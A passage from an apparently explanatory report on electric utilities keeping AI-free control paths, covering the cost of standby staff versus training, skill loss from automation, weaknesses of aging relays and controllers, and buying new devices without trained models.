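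Duplicate systems also cost money. No published estimate seems to give the price of AI-free paths for a whole sector, and the $11.5 million in the Senate bill was for research. A hypothetical utility with 500,000 customers shows what drives the cost. Keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours. At $120,000 per employee, staffing ten substations would cost $6 million a year, or $12 per customer. Training 20 existing workers for four days a year instead, at $500 per worker per day, would cost $40,000, or 8 cents per customer. Most of the extra money for permanent staff buys a faster response, so the utility could reserve them for sites where an hour's drive would be too slow.

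Research on automation suggests that people lose skills they never use, and CISA and its partners list this among the risks of AI. The cheapest remedy is to use the AI-free path for ordinary work. If the control centre gives orders for planned maintenance by telephone and crews open the breakers by hand, they practise the emergency procedure several times a year at little extra cost. This works less well for tasks that ordinary work never requires, such as running a whole region without forecasts.

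Old equipment also has flaws. Electromechanical relays drift out of adjustment, and the people who can repair them are retiring. Many older digital controllers accept commands without checking who sent them. Telephone companies are closing the copper lines that can power a simple handset from the exchange. A utility that keeps such equipment only because it contains no AI may avoid a rare danger but face more common ones.

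A control path can use new equipment and still be free of AI. A manufacturer can build a new switch, radio or relay with no trained model in it, and the utility can keep it off any network that an intruder could reach. Simple new devices also need fewer security updates, because they have less code to correct. They may become hard to buy if manufacturers add AI to every product, so utilities may need to ask for versions without it while manufacturers still make them.
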